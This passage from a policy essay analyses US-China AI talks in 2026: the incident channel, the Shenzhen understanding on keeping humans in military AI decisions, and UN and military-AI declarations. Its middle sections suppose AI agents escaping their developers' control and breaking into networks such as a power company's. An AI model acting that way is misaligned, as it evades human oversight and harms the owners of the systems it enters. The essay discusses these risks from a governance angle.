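| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
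| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The summaries agree on the substance and differ most clearly on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's own text kept "AI". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected its choice of words, which falls short of adopting the term.

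Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only what researchers call superintelligence. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but in an agreement to limit "super intelligence", the definition would determine whether the limit applied to today's chatbots or only to systems that nobody has built.

Neither passage defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or specifies how quickly a government must give warning. The two governments have also published nothing for AI like the annex to the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow, which specified the equipment, the languages and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Some commentators have compared the channel to that hotline, which was set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

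*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could be at least as useful for AI as the AI agreement, because officers who can reach each other are less likely to mistake an escaped agent for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

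### What would trigger a warning, and who would send it?

Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed warnings about uncontrolled agents and about cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI.

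The two governments share an interest in avoiding misunderstandings over accidents and in stopping criminals who attack both countries. But a government that has deliberately attacked the other will either stay silent or claim that an agent escaped. Suppose Washington finds an AI agent in an American power company's network, and Beijing says a Chinese laboratory lost control of it. The laboratory's logs might show whether that is true, but they could also reveal how its models work and what else it was testing. Warnings therefore involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections.

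The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. If unauthorised access by an agent is enough, as Triolo expects, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would require a warning whenever the victim was in the other country. Under Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm, it might not. The lower threshold would give earlier warning but produce more reports and require companies to disclose more of their failures to a rival government. Technical staff could routinely exchange reports of minor incidents and involve political leaders only in emergencies. Sisson thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

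Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which already tests Chinese models. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. Neither is a regulator, so a government that wanted prompt reports from companies would probably have to give somebody the power to demand them.

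Before a warning reaches another country, the developer must realise that the agent is its own and tell its government, and officials must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If each step took two days, the other country would hear about the incident six days late, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

The other side must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

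Each side can detect some failures to report. If Chinese engineers trace an intrusion to an American agent and no warning arrived, Beijing will know that either the American government failed to report it or the company failed to tell the government. But neither side would learn about an agent that escaped in the other country and stayed there, even if the incident showed that a developer's controls were failing. There is no stated consequence for keeping quiet, though the other side may stop sending warnings too.

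### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the US and China to use the Shenzhen meeting to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

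Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. This doesn't contradict Bessent, but it means the public knows of the understanding only from the American side.

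Bessent also described the agreement in different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack by 500 drones and let software choose the targets, this would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation, but not the first. Even under the first version, an officer could count as "involved" by approving a list of 200 targets in a minute without examining any of them.

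Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that armed forces need clear rules on which decisions humans must make. Without them, commanders under pressure could rely on whatever the machine recommends. He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, because few concrete scenarios exist so far.

Unlike the Lima understanding, this one would restrict something that armed forces want. Liao says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. The US defence department showed that it also wants freedom of action when it refused to let Anthropic prohibit the use of its models in lethal autonomous warfare. A side that secretly removed the human from a decision might gain a few valuable minutes in a battle, and inspectors would find the change very hard to detect, as the discussion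 of drones showed. In the earlier formula, G could be substantial and p close to zero. A written version with clear definitions would still help, because officers would know what their own government had forbidden, and some might refuse or report an illegal order.

Trump also said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. So far this is an intention to agree, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

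### Did the November dialogue take place?

In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange on AI by or in November. The presidents evidently discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may be the exchange both governments meant. But Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the new dialogue, and neither Bessent nor Trump described one when reporting the results, so it is unclear whether the officials who were supposed to compare testing methods ever did so. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

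Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before the meeting that the most realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no major breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could lead to more. The Shenzhen meeting may have met these expectations, but outsiders can't tell from what the governments have published.

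The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026), Trump says that Xi will attend. On 4 December, however, Trump told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek site MyPortal. If Xi comes, the two presidents could agree on a written text for the guardrails.

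Washington and Beijing may not have long, since the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. The AI talks began inside the trade consultations, so a new trade war could interrupt them. Washington released the November chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which showed how easily trade and AI become entangled. Moving the incident channel to technical agencies would partly protect it from trade disputes.

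### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump rejects international regulation of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". His promise of joint guardrails a day later may be consistent with this position, since an arrangement between two presidents would give no international body authority over American companies.

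The US government also wants to preserve America's lead in AI. Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. He sees no conflict between this aim and the military understanding, because he says keeping humans in command has nothing to do with who has the better technology. That is true of a decision to start a war, but less true of decisions in battle, where the side with faster systems could lose some of its advantage by waiting for a human.

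Xi's main theme is human control. In Washington he said the US and China had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This principle sets no limit on how capable AI may become. China has not offered to slow its AI development, and Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's plan for a slower race as an attempt to hold China back.

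Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He was at least partly right, since neither government has publicly proposed a limit on the capabilities of its own models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on for now. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep developing more capable models. McGuire still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

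I think the incident channel is the most promising of these steps, even though it lacks definitions and staff. Neither government would have to give up its lead or its hope of catching up, and the channel's first real test would show each side whether it can believe the other. The Shenzhen understanding deals with a more serious danger, but either government could break it much more easily without anyone noticing.

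### The United Nations and the declarations on military AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's risks and benefits, much as an older UN panel does for climate change. Governments meet for the dialogue once a year, with the first meeting set for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

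The resolution gives these two bodies clear tasks, but they place no duties on states, so there is nothing to verify or punish. It also limits both to non-military uses of AI. They could still help by giving governments an account of the dangers that did not come from a rival. The United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour. American officials object to UN bodies gaining influence over AI.

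China supports a larger role for the UN and has also proposed a body of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal is mainly about sharing technology with poorer countries and coordinating rules and standards. It could give real help to governments that feel excluded by American chip controls, and win China influence among them. As an inspectorate, it would face the same problem as a coalition led by Washington, because each power would doubt inspectors who answered to an organisation founded by its rival.

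The UN's new bodies do not cover military AI, which is addressed in separate declarations that are all voluntary. The United States launched one in 2023 that calls for measures such as careful testing and ways to shut down systems that behave unexpectedly. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

A second series of declarations comes from summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started on the responsible use of AI in the military. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the summit's principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear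 chains of command. The United States and China both declined to endorse them.
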